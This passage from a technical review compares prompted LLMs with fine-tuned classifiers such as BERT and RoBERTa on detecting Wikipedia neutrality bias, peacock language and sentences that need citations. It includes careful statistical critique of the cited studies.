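Without the policy, Sonnet 4.5 called 378 of the 400 sentences neutral and was barely more accurate than chance. With the policy explained, its score rose by 17 points to the best in the experiment. Ahamed and colleagues conclude that the prompt matters more than anything else in this task, including the choice of model. They suggest that newer models avoid strong judgments until they have enough context.

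Another difference between the prompts could account for part of the jump. All three prompts with a policy also included an instruction to count even slight violations as biased, and the prompt without a policy did not. That instruction lowers the threshold for flagging a sentence even if the model ignores the policy. All three models flagged more sentences once they had it. Claude 3 Haiku's flags rose from 211 to 353, and its accuracy fell slightly. The minimal prompt that Ashkinaze and colleagues used already included the line about slight violations, and adding the policy made no difference in their experiment. They tested different models, so the comparison is inconclusive, but a fifth prompt with that line and no policy would have been a useful control.

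Explanations and examples did little for Sonnet 4.5 once it had the rules. Explaining the rules led to five more correct verdicts out of 400, and adding examples led to eight fewer, a loss that was not statistically significant. One of the examples changed "Obama is a hypocrite" to "Critics called Obama a hypocrite", a distinction that GPT-4 had missed. Claude 3 Haiku did benefit from examples, scoring four points higher with them than with the rules alone.

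This is how Sonnet 4.5's verdicts compared with the labels in its best run.

| Label | Flagged as biased | Passed as neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Biased (201) | 137 | 64 |
| Neutral (199) | 60 | 139 |

The model missed 32 percent of the biased sentences and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the neutral ones. Ahamed and colleagues consider these similar error rates a good property in a moderation tool, but that depends on how the tool is used. A tool that interrupts people as they write might need far fewer false flags, even if it misses more biased sentences.

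A side experiment by Ahamed and colleagues showed that the wording of a prompt can greatly change the answers. They took the 201 sentences labelled biased and asked for the type of bias: framing (loaded wording), epistemological (wording that makes a claim sound more or less certain), demographic, or none. When the prompt gave only the names of the types, the answer was "none" for 10 sentences. Adding a one-line definition of each type raised that to 120. With a fuller explanation the count was 43, and with examples it was 47. The sentences have no human labels for type, so the experiment can't show which prompt classified them best, but by the corpus's labels every "none" was wrong.

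### The result on medical text

Ahamed and colleagues sorted the 400 sentences by keyword, classing a sentence as medical if it contained a word such as "treatment" or "clinical". The model's verdicts in its best run disagreed with the labels on 64.3 percent of medical sentences, against 31 percent overall. Ahamed and colleagues warn of systematic failure in medicine and call for specialized prompts, further training or human review there.

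The 64.3 percent is 9 sentences out of 14, of which four were false flags and five were misses. With so few sentences, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 85 percent. The medical group also stands out partly because it is the worst of nine groups. Ahamed and colleagues acknowledge that the small groups make these estimates unreliable.

Some figures in the breakdown are also wrong. It gives an error rate of 31.4 percent for nine legal sentences, but two errors would be 22.2 percent and three would be 33.3 percent. The 35.2 percent rate for 63 cultural sentences doesn't match a whole number of errors either. Together, the published rates imply about 128 errors, but the confusion matrix contains 124. The discrepancy is small, but it is another reason not to base a policy for medical articles on this result.

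The larger groups are more informative. The model disagreed with the label on 22 of 81 political sentences, or 27 percent, the lowest rate of any group. Ahamed and colleagues think political bias is easier to detect because it often involves partisan adjectives and loaded verbs. That would fit the pattern in the earlier experiment. It may also mean that the model misses biased political sentences without such words, but a single rate for the group can't show this.

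### Whether 69 percent is better than 63

It's tempting to read the two experiments as progress from 63 percent with GPT-4 to 69 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.69 \times 0.31}{400} + \frac{0.63 \times 0.37}{300}} \approx 0.036$$

so the 95 percent interval for the six-point gain runs from about −1 to +13 points. The gain may well be real, but these samples are too small to establish it. To detect a true difference of six points reliably (four times out of five), researchers would need to test each model on about 1,000 sentences. Both figures are also the highest from a table of several prompts and models, which tends to inflate them.

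The tests also use different neutral sentences. Ashkinaze and colleagues used editors' rewrites, which keep the contentious subject and sometimes part of the bias. Ahamed and colleagues used the corpus's separate set of neutral sentences, which no editor had changed. These are probably easier to tell apart from the biased sentences, and if so, some of the six points reflect an easier test.

A comparison within the newer experiment is safer, because all the models judged the same 400 sentences. With the policy explained, Claude 3 Haiku got 56.5 percent right and Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model in the same line, got 65.5 percent. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, which amounts to 36 sentences. Newer LLMs seem to be better at this task, though the best one in this experiment still disagreed with the label on nearly a third of the sentences. Label errors probably account for some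 of that. On the other hand, Wikipedia's text is public and LLMs train on it, so any of these models may have been trained on some of the test sentences.

### Leanings in 2026 models

Models released in 2026 still disagree widely about how much to flag. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ratings from four LLMs: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral-Medium-3.5. The models rated the Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles on 1,394 government members from around the world. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that the company xAI generates with its LLM, Grok. Each model received a definition of neutrality modelled on NPOV and rated whole articles on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the subject to strongly biased in favour.

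DeepSeek rated 86.9 percent of the articles neutral, and Claude only 25 percent. All four models gave the same rating to 24 percent of articles. Their ratings were mostly within a point of one another and seldom differed on the direction of bias, so the disagreement was largely about how slanted an article must be to count as biased.

Vlahos and colleagues had no human ratings to compare these results with, so their study doesn't show which judge is right, but it does limit how accurate they can all be. On the Wikipedia articles alone, DeepSeek answered "neutral" for 90 percent and Claude for 35 percent, so they disagreed on at least 55 percent of the articles. One of them was wrong each time they disagreed. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 55 percent, and at least one of them was wrong on more than a quarter of the articles.

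The definition of neutrality made little difference here. When the researchers removed it and repeated the ratings on 100 pairs of articles, 86 percent of the ratings stayed the same. This agrees with the 2024 experiment but contrasts with the result for Sonnet 4.5, whose flags rose from 22 to 166 when it received the rules.

One also cannot infer a model's leaning from its maker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the bare question was the most lenient judge in the experiment with 400 sentences, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the strictest of these four. But the two had different prompts, and Sonnet judged single sentences while Opus judged articles of several thousand words, which contain much more to object to. Anyone who plans to use an LLM to judge neutrality will have to measure its leaning with the prompt and kind of passage they intend to use.

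### Small models trained on the same corpus

The Neutrality Corpus has far more labelled sentences than a prompt can hold, but small masked models can learn from all of them. *Towards Detection of Subjective Bias using Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2020) tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on whole sentences from the corpus. According to *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (2023), the best result was an accuracy of 71.6 percent, achieved by averaging the predictions of several such models.

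In *TSM-BENCH*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) trained similar classifiers, but used them to check the output of LLMs they had asked to neutralize biased Wikipedia text. For English, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on 150,000 pairs, each a sentence before and after an edit that mentioned NPOV. They also collected pairs in Portuguese and Vietnamese, and pairs of whole paragraphs in English.

| Text | Labelled examples | Accuracy |
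|---|---|---|
| English sentences | 300,000 | 73% |
| Portuguese sentences | 5,738 | 63% |
| Vietnamese sentences | 2,370 | 58% |
| English paragraphs | 9,342 | 58% |

The small fine-tuned model's 73 percent is best compared with GPT-4's 63 percent, because the neutral examples in both tests were editors' rewrites. Sonnet 4.5's 69 percent was probably on an easier set. In these tests, a small model fine-tuned on many English examples did better than the prompted LLMs, perhaps by ten points over GPT-4 and by less over Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is rough because none of these studies ran a prompted LLM and a fine-tuned model on the same sentences from the corpus, and because a fine-tuned model can gain points by learning the quirks of the labels.

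Fine-tuned models lose their advantage when training examples are scarce. The Portuguese and Vietnamese classifiers, trained on a few thousand examples, did no better than GPT-4 did in English with none. But scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because the paragraph classifier had more examples than the Portuguese one and still scored lower.

The researchers looked at the low-scoring data and found that many edits mentioning NPOV have little to do with tone. Some of these edits correct facts about politics or history. One biased paragraph, about Bangladesh, gives the country's rank by population and by area and compares the size of its Muslim population with India's. It contains no word that a classifier could learn to recognize as biased. The researchers tried more keywords, looser filters, other models and other training settings, but none helped much. A small model trained on such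 edits has the same difficulty as the LLMs with sentences that lack a conspicuous word.

A fine-tuned classifier also learns Wikipedia's style. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) describes such models as well suited to assessing tone within Wikipedia and generally high-performing, though 73 percent seems low for that second description. It advises against using them to compare Wikipedia with other publications without further evaluation, because a difference in score may only reflect a difference in style. Such a model could rate a newspaper article as biased just because it isn't written like an encyclopedia.

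### The Wikimedia Foundation's peacock test

The Wikimedia Foundation ran an LLM and a small model on the same examples for the narrower problem of detecting peacock (promotional) language. Its staff wanted to know whether a model could do this well enough to power a feature for editors. *Detecting Peacock behavior with LLMs*, the Foundation's 2024 task log, records the target they set beforehand of precision above 0.70 and recall above 0.50.

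The staff expected that detecting peacock language might be easier than judging neutrality in general. The task requires checking the source of any praise as well as spotting it, because Wikipedia allows praise that the article attributes to a reputable source. The test set consisted of 522 articles, half with peacock language and half without.

The staff tried two LLMs, Google's Gemma and Cohere's Aya 23, and fine-tuned BERT for comparison. The copy of Gemma on the Foundation's servers stopped responding after about 200 requests. The best LLM result came from Aya 23 with no examples in the prompt. The staff later ran the BERT model, which was trained only on peacock language, on articles that editors had marked with four related warnings.

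| Model and violation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Target for peacock language | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Aya 23, peacock language | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| BERT, peacock language | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| BERT, written like an advertisement | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| BERT, written from a fan's point of view | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| BERT, autobiography | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| BERT, weasel words | 0.71 | 0.06 |

BERT met the precision target but missed the recall target. Aya 23 fell well short of both. The figures barely support the staff's claim that Aya 23 picked up some signal and did better than chance. On a balanced set, a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.24 mean that it flagged 24 percent of the articles with peacock language and about 20 percent of those without. With 261 articles in each group, a gap that small could be due to chance. BERT showed a clear difference, flagging 40 percent of the articles with peacock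 language and about 16 percent of those without.

Adding examples to the prompt made Aya 23 worse. The staff varied the examples' format, number and mix, but the model still tended to give every article the same answer, and they abandoned the approach.

BERT also needed tuning. Its first good run had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of only 0.15. Adjusting the training settings raised these to 0.69 and 0.23, and further changes produced the final result. The staff appear to have checked these changes against the same 522 articles used for the final scores, so those scores may somewhat overstate BERT's performance. The gap between BERT and Aya 23 is probably too large for this to explain. But Aya 23 was a modest model even in 2024, so its failure is very weak evidence about the LLMs available now.

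The results on related violations show the drawback of training a model for one rule. BERT missed at least 90 percent of articles that read like advertisements, although advertising and peacock language overlap heavily. The few flags it raised were mostly correct. If those test sets were also balanced, it wrongly flagged only 2 or 3 percent of their clean articles, compared with 16 percent in the peacock set. Because it flagged fewer articles of both kinds, violating and clean, lowering the threshold for these violations might recover some recall. The staff noted that trade-off and added that small models may take more upkeep, because each policy needs its own, whereas one LLM could in principle serve several.

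They also planned a comparison with a plain list of typical peacock words. This is a sensible check for any judge of tone, given how much the LLMs relied on conspicuous words. Neither of the LLM experiments on the Neutrality Corpus included this comparison, so it remains possible that a word list would have done nearly as well as GPT-4.

### From whole articles to paragraphs

The Foundation's research team next trained four small models on several languages, again labelling whole articles. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Retrain peacock detection model for production use* (2025) reports accuracies of 53 to 62 percent. The best was XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, with a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.45.

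One of the four models, a version of XLM-RoBERTa for long documents, could process 4,096 tokens of an article, while the others could process 512. The extra text didn't make it more accurate. It flagged 77 percent of the articles with peacock language, but also about 63 percent of those without it. Its F1 of 0.64 was the highest of the four, but flagging every article would have scored 0.67.

The engineers who took over the work also noticed that half the examples in the test set contained peacock language, while they expected a far smaller share in real use. If 10 percent of articles contained it, XLM-RoBERTa would correctly flag about 45 of every 1,000 articles and wrongly flag about 200. The engineers considered testing on a more realistic mix and adjusting either the threshold or the training data to match.

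By then the Foundation had begun to evaluate its models on paragraphs and sentences, and it retrained them on those smaller units, using data drawn from about 2,000 edits with peacock language. A paragraph suits a tool that comments on what someone has just written better than a whole article does, and the model doesn't have to find a few promotional words in a long text. But Quaremba and colleagues got 58 percent on English paragraphs, which suggests that shorter text alone does not make neutrality easy to judge. Their figure may not apply to peacock language, which is a narrower problem. According to Wikimedia Foundation's *AI/ML Request*, a Foundation model now supports Tone Check, a feature that comments on promotional wording, in 17 languages.

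### Newer models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a model released in the second half of the year on Wikipedia's neutrality labels. The highest score for a prompted LLM on the Neutrality Corpus in these studies is 69 percent, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. LLMs have since improved greatly at other tasks, but it is unknown how much of that improvement carries over to this one, or whether the newest models still trail a fine-tuned RoBERTa.

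The closest recent evidence comes from news articles. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark from October, tested six models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3, on detecting features of an article that can trigger cognitive biases in its readers. Without examples, the models' F1 scores, pooled over all types of bias, ranged from 0.45 to 0.62. With ten examples, they rose to between 0.64 and 0.69, and Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than the others. Two human annotators scored 0.745 when compared with each other.

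Ten examples brought significant gains for four of the six models, including 17 points for Claude Opus 4.8, while three examples were too few for most. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, ten examples made no difference to accuracy. Newer models may make better use of examples. Examples may also help more when a small team of annotators has applied its own categories consistently than when the labels come from many editors with different standards, as in the Neutrality Corpus.

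Even with examples, the models identified the complete set of triggers in at most 13 percent of articles, while the two annotators matched each other on 36 percent. The task also differs from applying NPOV, because a news article can trigger a reader's biases without stating any opinion as fact, and a dull sentence can give a fringe view more credit than Wikipedia's policy allows.

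## Judging whether a sentence needs a source

Studies of citation-needed detection have compared prompted LLMs and fine-tuned models more directly than work on the Neutrality Corpus has so far. Two studies from 2026 tested both kinds of model, and the fine-tuned models did much better in each. The labels record where editors put footnotes, and the fine-tuned models had trained on thousands of these labels, while the LLMs had at most four in the prompt. The fine-tuned models could have done better because they applied the verifiability policy better, or because they had learned where footnotes usually go.

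### Building the Reference Need model

Baigutanova and colleagues built their model for the Wikimedia Foundation, which now runs it as a public service. They wanted it to work in ten large language editions but trained it on only the five with the most material: English, French, German, Spanish and Russian. They drew 20,000 sentences from each edition's featured articles, half with a footnote and half without, for a total of 100,000. The 30,000 test sentences come from all ten editions, including the five with no training labels.

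The data was split by article, so no article had sentences in both the training and test sets. Otherwise, the model could have scored higher on the test by learning during training which articles were heavily footnoted.

They also varied how much context the model received. The input described earlier, with the language code, section title and neighbouring sentences, worked best. It raised the AUC-ROC by 0.111, from about 0.65 with the sentence alone to 0.765. Replacing DistilBERT with the best of the larger masked models added only 0.012. The whole paragraph worked less well than the two neighbouring sentences, perhaps because a long paragraph doesn't fit into 128 tokens.

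Context should help because the section heading can change whether a sentence needs a source. A sentence about a scientist who betrays the crew needs no source under "Plot" but certainly needs one under "Early life". Context also reveals when a sentence is the last in its paragraph, because the field for the next sentence is empty. Editors often put one footnote at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it, and the labels count only a footnote on the sentence itself. A model can therefore gain accuracy by flagging last sentences, although the policy treats them like any others. The published experiments don't show how much of the 0.111 comes from this.

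The fine-tuned model is right on 69 percent of the test sentences. It flags 69 percent of the sentences with a footnote and 31 percent of those without. It does about as well in Portuguese, Persian and Italian, which it had no labels for, as in the training languages, and somewhat worse in Chinese and Japanese. The Foundation deployed a version compressed for speed, which flags 74 percent of the sentences with a footnote and 39 percent of those without, and is right on 68 percent overall.

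### From sentences to an article score

The service gives each article a reference need score, meaning the share of the sentences needing a source that don't have one. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023) introduced this measure and computed it by running an older classifier over every sentence. Baigutanova and colleagues skip the sentences that already have a citation. An editor has judged that these need one, so the model only has to classify the rest:

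$$RN = \frac{\text{uncited sentences that the model flags}}{\text{cited sentences} + \text{uncited sentences that the model flags}}$$

If an article has 30 cited sentences and the model flags 10 uncited ones as needing a source, the score is 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25, meaning that a quarter of the sentences that need a source lack one.

The model's false flags inflate an article's score. A featured article with 30 cited sentences and 20 uncited ones should score 0, because according to the labels none of the 20 needs a source. But the deployed model flags 39 percent of such sentences, or about 8, so the article scores 8/38 = 0.21. If the article had 10 more sentences that needed a source and lacked one, the model would flag about 7 of them, and the score would be 15/45 = 0.33 instead of the correct 0.25. The second version still scores higher than the first, but by about 0.12 instead of 0.25.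 Someone who took the first version's 0.21 as accurate would conclude that one claim in five is missing its source, when the article is one of the best-sourced on the site.

### Prompted LLMs and the Citation-Needed model

Baigutanova and colleagues gave the same input to four LLMs, including two versions of Llama 3 70B compressed to different degrees. They turned the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a score, as described earlier, so answering "yes" far too often doesn't lower an LLM's AUC-ROC, as long as it gives "yes" a higher probability for sentences with a footnote than for those without.

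They also included the Citation-Needed model, which Redi, Morgan and colleagues built for English Wikipedia and described in *Citation Needed* (2019). It is a recurrent neural network, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time. The last column of the table is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | AUC-ROC | Flagged, with a footnote | Flagged, without a footnote |
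|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.557 | 89% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.595 | 56% | 43% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.607 | 79% | 67% |
| Llama 3 70B, compressed to 4 bits | 0.619 | 78% | 65% |
| Citation-Needed (English only) | 0.650 | 40% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned DistilBERT, before compression | 0.765 | 69% | 31% |

Three of the four LLMs flagged most of the sentences that have no footnote. A higher threshold would have reduced these flags, but the LLMs would still have performed poorly because they also ranked the sentences badly (AUC-ROC of about 0.6).

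This comparison is weak evidence of how well the best LLMs would do. All four were openly available models from 2024, which Baigutanova and colleagues chose because similar models might one day run on the Foundation's own machines. The researchers used one prompt without examples and acknowledge that extensive work on it might improve the results.

The Citation-Needed model reached an average F1 of 0.904 when Redi and colleagues tested it on English featured articles. On the English featured articles in the newer test, its F1 was 0.491 and its accuracy was 59 percent. The articles had changed in the intervening years, but the difference in labels is probably more important. Redi and colleagues took their "no citation" sentences only from paragraphs without any footnotes. In the newer data, many of these sentences come from paragraphs that do have a footnote, and their wording doesn't distinguish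 them from the sentences around them.

The older test also had an easy clue. An article's introduction has few footnotes, because the body repeats its claims and cites them there. In the 2019 data, being in the introduction correlated at −0.62 with the "citation" label. No other feature that Redi and colleagues list came close; the verb "say", for instance, correlated at 0.11. With equal numbers of both labels, a correlation of −0.62 means that flagging every sentence outside the introduction would be right about 80 percent of the time. The model's 0.904 is a real improvement on that, but a much smaller one than its improvement on a coin toss.

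Redi and colleagues also tested the model on sentences that fact-checkers had labelled in British and US political debates. It classified most of them as needing no citation, because they are written so differently from encyclopedia sentences. Another version predicted the reason a sentence needed a citation, such as a quotation or a statistic. Its F1 averaged only 0.28 across eight reasons, too low for an editor to rely on its explanations.

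### GPT-5.2 and Gemini in 18 languages

Quaremba and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They tested two commercial LLMs from 2025, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, against fine-tuned masked language models, including multilingual BERT (mBERT), and three fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models. For each of 18 languages, they planned to use 5,000 balanced sentences for training and 500 for testing. They labelled a sentence as needing a source if its paragraph had a citation.

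They wrote two prompts for the LLMs. In the short one, they asked only whether the claim required a citation. In the long one, they added a list of reasons that Redi and colleagues had compiled from Wikipedia's documentation and the answers of 36 editors. For example, they told the LLM to ask for sources for quotations, statistics, scientific claims and historical facts that aren't common knowledge, but not for common knowledge or plot summaries. They tried each prompt with and without four labelled examples, so each LLM had four set-ups.

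In English, the best LLM result was 82.0 percent, from GPT-5.2 with the short prompt and examples, compared with 88.7 percent for mBERT and 89.7 percent for the fine-tuned Llama. Averaged over all 18 languages, the best LLM set-up (Gemini with the short prompt and examples) scored 62.9 percent, mBERT 71.3 percent and the fine-tuned Llama 70.7 percent. The LLMs look better in the table than in this average because the table gives the best of the eight set-ups for each language separately.

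| Language | Best LLM result | mBERT | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.0% | 88.7% | 89.7% |
| Portuguese | 63.0% | 78.9% | 78.6% |
| German | 59.8% | 64.7% | 66.0% |
| Dutch | 55.0% | 63.3% | 61.2% |
| Turkish | 72.2% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| Ukrainian | 55.6% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Bulgarian | 63.0% | 59.7% | 53.5% |
| Uzbek | 67.2% | 68.1% | 57.7% |
| Norwegian | 54.6% | 69.3% | 65.7% |
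| Albanian | 64.4% | 70.5% | 69.8% |
| Average of all 18 | 64.3% | 71.3% | 70.7% |

LLMs matched or beat these two models in Turkish and Bulgarian, and in Uzbek they did about as well as mBERT and much better than Llama. With 500 test sentences, each score has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the Turkish result is a tie. None of the models did well in Bulgarian. The dataset has only 1,867 Uzbek sentences labelled as needing no source, too few for the planned split, and mBERT's scores across its three Uzbek training runs had a standard deviation of 14 points.

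Accuracy and F1 together show what kinds of mistakes the LLMs made. In English, GPT-5.2 in its best set-up flagged about 237 of the 250 sentences labelled as needing a source and about 77 of the 250 labelled as not needing one. The fine-tuned Llama flagged about 230 and 31. GPT-5.2 missed fewer sentences that needed a source, and scored lower only because it wrongly flagged more of the others. In Dutch, with the short prompt and no examples, GPT-5.2 barely distinguished between the two groups, flagging 243 of the 250 sentences that needed a source and 240 of the 250 that didn't.

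The long prompt, which lists the exceptions, helped in English. Without examples, GPT-5.2's score rose from 75.0 to 80.6 percent and Gemini's from 75.8 to 79.2. But over all 18 languages both LLMs did slightly worse with the long prompt, and they did much worse in Italian, where GPT-5.2 fell from 60.5 to 55.2 percent and Gemini from 64.2 to 52.6.

This is probably because the English labels happen to fit the written rules, while many of the labels in other languages don't. The English sentences without citations include many plot summaries, which the long prompt explicitly exempts. In German, 33 percent of the sentences labelled as needing no source contain a number, compared with 35 percent of those labelled as needing one. Many of these numbers are presumably dates and figures for which the prompt requires a source. If so, an LLM that followed the instructions more closely would agree less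 with the labels.

Examples worked better than explanations. Adding four examples to the short prompt raised the average from 59.0 to 62.9 for Gemini and from 58.3 to 61.6 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 gained more than ten points in Uzbek. Four examples are too few to teach a model Uzbek, so they must have conveyed something about the labels, perhaps just that "no citation needed" is a common answer.

### Three training objectives

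The 8-billion-parameter models are text generators, so they can be fine-tuned into classifiers in more than one way. Quaremba and colleagues compared three, which differ in the error that training reduces. Suppose a training example is a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, containing the instructions, then the sentence with its context, then the correct answer $A$ in a fixed format.

Full-token loss trains the model to predict every token from the ones before it, including the instructions and the Wikipedia text:

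$$L_{\text{full}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Target-only loss counts only the tokens of the answer:

$$L_{\text{target}} = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Encoder-style training does away with the written answer. It takes $h$, the model's internal representation at the last token of the input, and feeds it to a small added network, a classifier head, that outputs a probability for each of the two labels $y$:

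$$L_{\text{head}} = -\log p(y \mid h)$$

If an example has 200 tokens and the answer takes up six of them, only the digit 0 or 1 gives the verdict. With full-token loss, that digit is one of 200 terms, and most of the training goes into predicting encyclopedia prose. With target-only loss, it is one of six, and the other five soon stop mattering because they are always the same. A classifier head is trained only on the verdict.

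The table gives the average accuracy over the 18 languages, partly calculated from the paper's averages for groups of languages.

| Model | Full-token | Target-only | Classifier head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 61.1% | 62.7% | 70.2% |
| Llama | 70.1% | 69.9% | 70.7% |
| Qwen | 68.1% | 70.0% | 70.5% |

The classifier head has the best average for all three models, but it helps only Aya greatly and makes little difference for Llama. Other methods do better in some languages. In Uzbek, for example, Qwen scored 72.0 percent with target-only loss and 58.6 percent with a classifier head. Quaremba and colleagues attribute the head's weaker results in the middle group of languages to Uzbek alone. This is true for Qwen, but Llama's full-token version still leads in that group without Uzbek because it also did better in Bulgarian.

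The best scores are strikingly close. Three 8-billion-parameter models from different developers, and an mBERT a small fraction of their size, all average between 70 and 71.3 percent. Quaremba and colleagues suggest that mBERT may do well because its pretraining text came entirely from Wikipedia. The labels may also limit how well all the models can score. If footnote placement is partly arbitrary, even a larger model can't predict it beyond a certain accuracy.

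### Training in English and judging other languages

Many small editions have few featured articles to train on, so Quaremba and colleagues also trained models on English labels alone and tested them in ten other languages. On machine translations of the English test sentences, Llama reached up to 87 percent accuracy and mBERT about 74 percent in the better-resourced languages. Accuracy was 15 to 20 points lower on real sentences from each edition.

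Quaremba and colleagues treat this drop as a serious limitation on practical use. It is less serious than it looks, because the real sentences are harder for all the models, including those trained on an edition's own labels. The following averages over the ten languages compare the English-trained models with the locally trained ones.

| Training labels | Llama | mBERT |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 65.2% | 58.7% |
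| English, then 500 local | 67.8% | 63.0% |
| Up to 5,000 local | 66.7% | 68.8% |

Llama lost only a point and a half when trained on English instead of the local language, so most of its 20-point drop must come from the harder test, not the change of language. Training on English plus 500 local labels gave a higher average than local training because local training went badly in Bulgarian and Uzbek. In six of the ten languages, local labels alone were still better.

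Local labels matter much more for mBERT. Trained only on English, it averaged 58.7 percent, below the 60.8 percent Gemini got in these languages with the short prompt and four examples. Training on five hundred local labels moved it ahead of Gemini and added 11 points in Albanian. The DistilBERT model transferred better, at least to Portuguese, Persian and Italian, possibly because it was trained on five languages at once.

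An edition with no labels could thus use an English-trained Llama, which beat every LLM set-up in eight of the ten languages (all but Uzbek and Armenian). If its editors can label a few hundred sentences, they should. *ALPET* (2025) explores a way to get more out of those labels in Albanian, Basque and Catalan by having software pick the sentences that would be most useful to label next.

### Knowledge of the policy or of footnotes

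The best reason to doubt that these scores measure knowledge of the policy is that experienced editors do badly on them. Redi and colleagues showed Wikipedia editors featured articles with the citation markers removed and asked whether highlighted sentences needed a citation. Measured against the original footnotes, individual editors had an average F1 of 0.766, compared with the model's 0.904. The editors recognised nearly all the sentences that had a citation, but they also asked for citations on many that didn't. (The exact gap is uncertain, since the editors' published scores for the two classes, 0.978 and 0.608, don't average to 0.766.)

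A recurrent network from 2019 was better than Wikipedia's editors at predicting whether a sentence had a citation, which is a different skill from applying the verifiability policy to a new sentence. Redi and colleagues suggest that the editors, working quickly on unfamiliar articles, fell back on the policy's general demand that anything likely to be challenged should have a source. The articles' writers knew the conventions of the topic and had often discussed individual footnotes at length, and the model had learned from the decisions of many such writers.

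Like the editors, GPT-5.2 finds nearly all the cited sentences but flags too many others. Whether it really flags too many depends on whether the labels are right. In Norwegian, with the short prompt and examples, it flagged 95 percent of the sentences labelled as needing a source and 90 percent of the rest, for an accuracy of 52.6 percent. But in the sample of ordinary Norwegian articles that Quaremba and colleagues checked by hand, 92 of the 100 sentences needed a source. If GPT-5.2 flagged those sentences at the same rates, it would be right about 88 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the fine-tuned Llama. The 88 percent is only an extrapolation, because they didn't run GPT-5.2 on these sentences. Even if it were that accurate, an editor would have little use for a model that flags nine sentences in ten.

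Part of the problem is that a sentence without a footnote may still need one. Wright and Augenstein (2020) argue in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection as Positive Unlabelled Learning* that annotators mark only the clear-cut cases, so some of the sentences they leave unmarked should have been marked. Their method treats unmarked sentences as unlabelled and tries to find the ones the annotators missed. It beat the best earlier results on two of the three English tasks they studied (citation-needed detection, rumours on Twitter and claims in political speeches). Neither of the 2026 studies uses such a correction.

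Results on a related task, deciding which claims are worth fact-checking, fit the suspicion that the source of the labels matters. Some datasets for this task come with the written guidelines that annotators followed. When *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2024) put those guidelines into prompts, LLMs did about as well as existing methods on five datasets, and sometimes better. Those prompts contained the rules that had produced the labels, whereas a prompt that quotes Wikipedia's policy doesn't if the labels come from footnotes.

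*MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026) is the opposite case. On its dataset, which covers 16 languages, the paper's fine-tuned models consistently beat 15 LLMs that were given no examples. But half of the dataset is formal text, in which the claims worth checking come from fact-checking articles and the claims not worth checking come from Wikipedia. Every Wikipedia sentence is labelled not worth checking, on the grounds that Wikipedia is common knowledge. A trained model could do very well on this half by telling an encyclopedia from a fact-checking site. An LLM without examples has no labelled data from which to learn this pattern. It would probably also label the sentence about London's £503 billion economy worth checking, which the dataset's rule would count as an error.

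Still, habit can't fully explain the gap. The English-trained Llama had no Ukrainian or Norwegian labels to learn local customs from, and it beat the LLMs in both languages by more than six points. But it had two advantages that have little to do with policy. Its English labels came from the same labelling rule, and they were evenly split, so it had learned to leave a good share of sentences unflagged. An LLM that flags 95 percent of sentences can't score much above 50 percent on a balanced test, even if it would rank the sentences well. Quaremba and colleagues recorded only the LLMs' yes-or-no answers, so nobody can tell how GPT-5.2 would have done with a better threshold. The older LLMs did get scores, and they ranked sentences poorly.

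Some evidence suggests that LLMs have learned what Wikipedia's editors object to. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) asked people and 11 LLMs which of two Wikipedia sentences should have a citation. Every sentence had an editorial tag, such as "vague" or "dubious". Because the judges had to choose exactly one sentence from each pair, a general tendency to say "yes" couldn't affect the result. People chose sentences tagged "citation needed" 58.7 percent of the time, GPT-5 68.6 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 70.1 percent and Llama 70B 74.8 percent.

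Ando and Harada wanted to match the preferences of ordinary readers, so they regard this as a bias from training data. (The LLMs agreed with people on at most 63 percent of pairs, but only one person judged each pair, so it's unclear how much higher agreement could go.) For an editorial judge on Wikipedia, though, agreeing with editors more than with the general public is a good sign. Each tag also records an editor's objection to a specific sentence, which is closer to what the policy means by "challenged" than a missing footnote is. But the test doesn't show how the LLMs would do on sentences that no editor had tagged.

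So the two studies support using a fine-tuned model to predict where the editors of a good article would put a footnote, which is what a tool that helps newcomers follow local practice needs. The evidence doesn't yet favour either kind of model for finding claims that readers are likely to dispute. To compare them, several editors would have to judge the same sentences without seeing the footnotes. The sentences would have to come from enough ordinary articles to include a fair number that need no source. Both kinds of model could then be scored against the editors' labels.

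## Checking whether a cited source supports a sentence

Checking whether a source supports a sentence depends much less on knowing editors' habits than predicting where they put footnotes does, because the judge can compare the sentence with the source. This skill should also carry over from one kind of text to another. A researcher commenting in Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim* expected small models fine-tuned on general fact-checking data to work on Wikipedia without further training, and to do about as well as LLMs or better.

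### From a footnote to a verdict

An automated check has four steps:

1. Work out which claim the footnote belongs to, and split it into parts if it makes several assertions.
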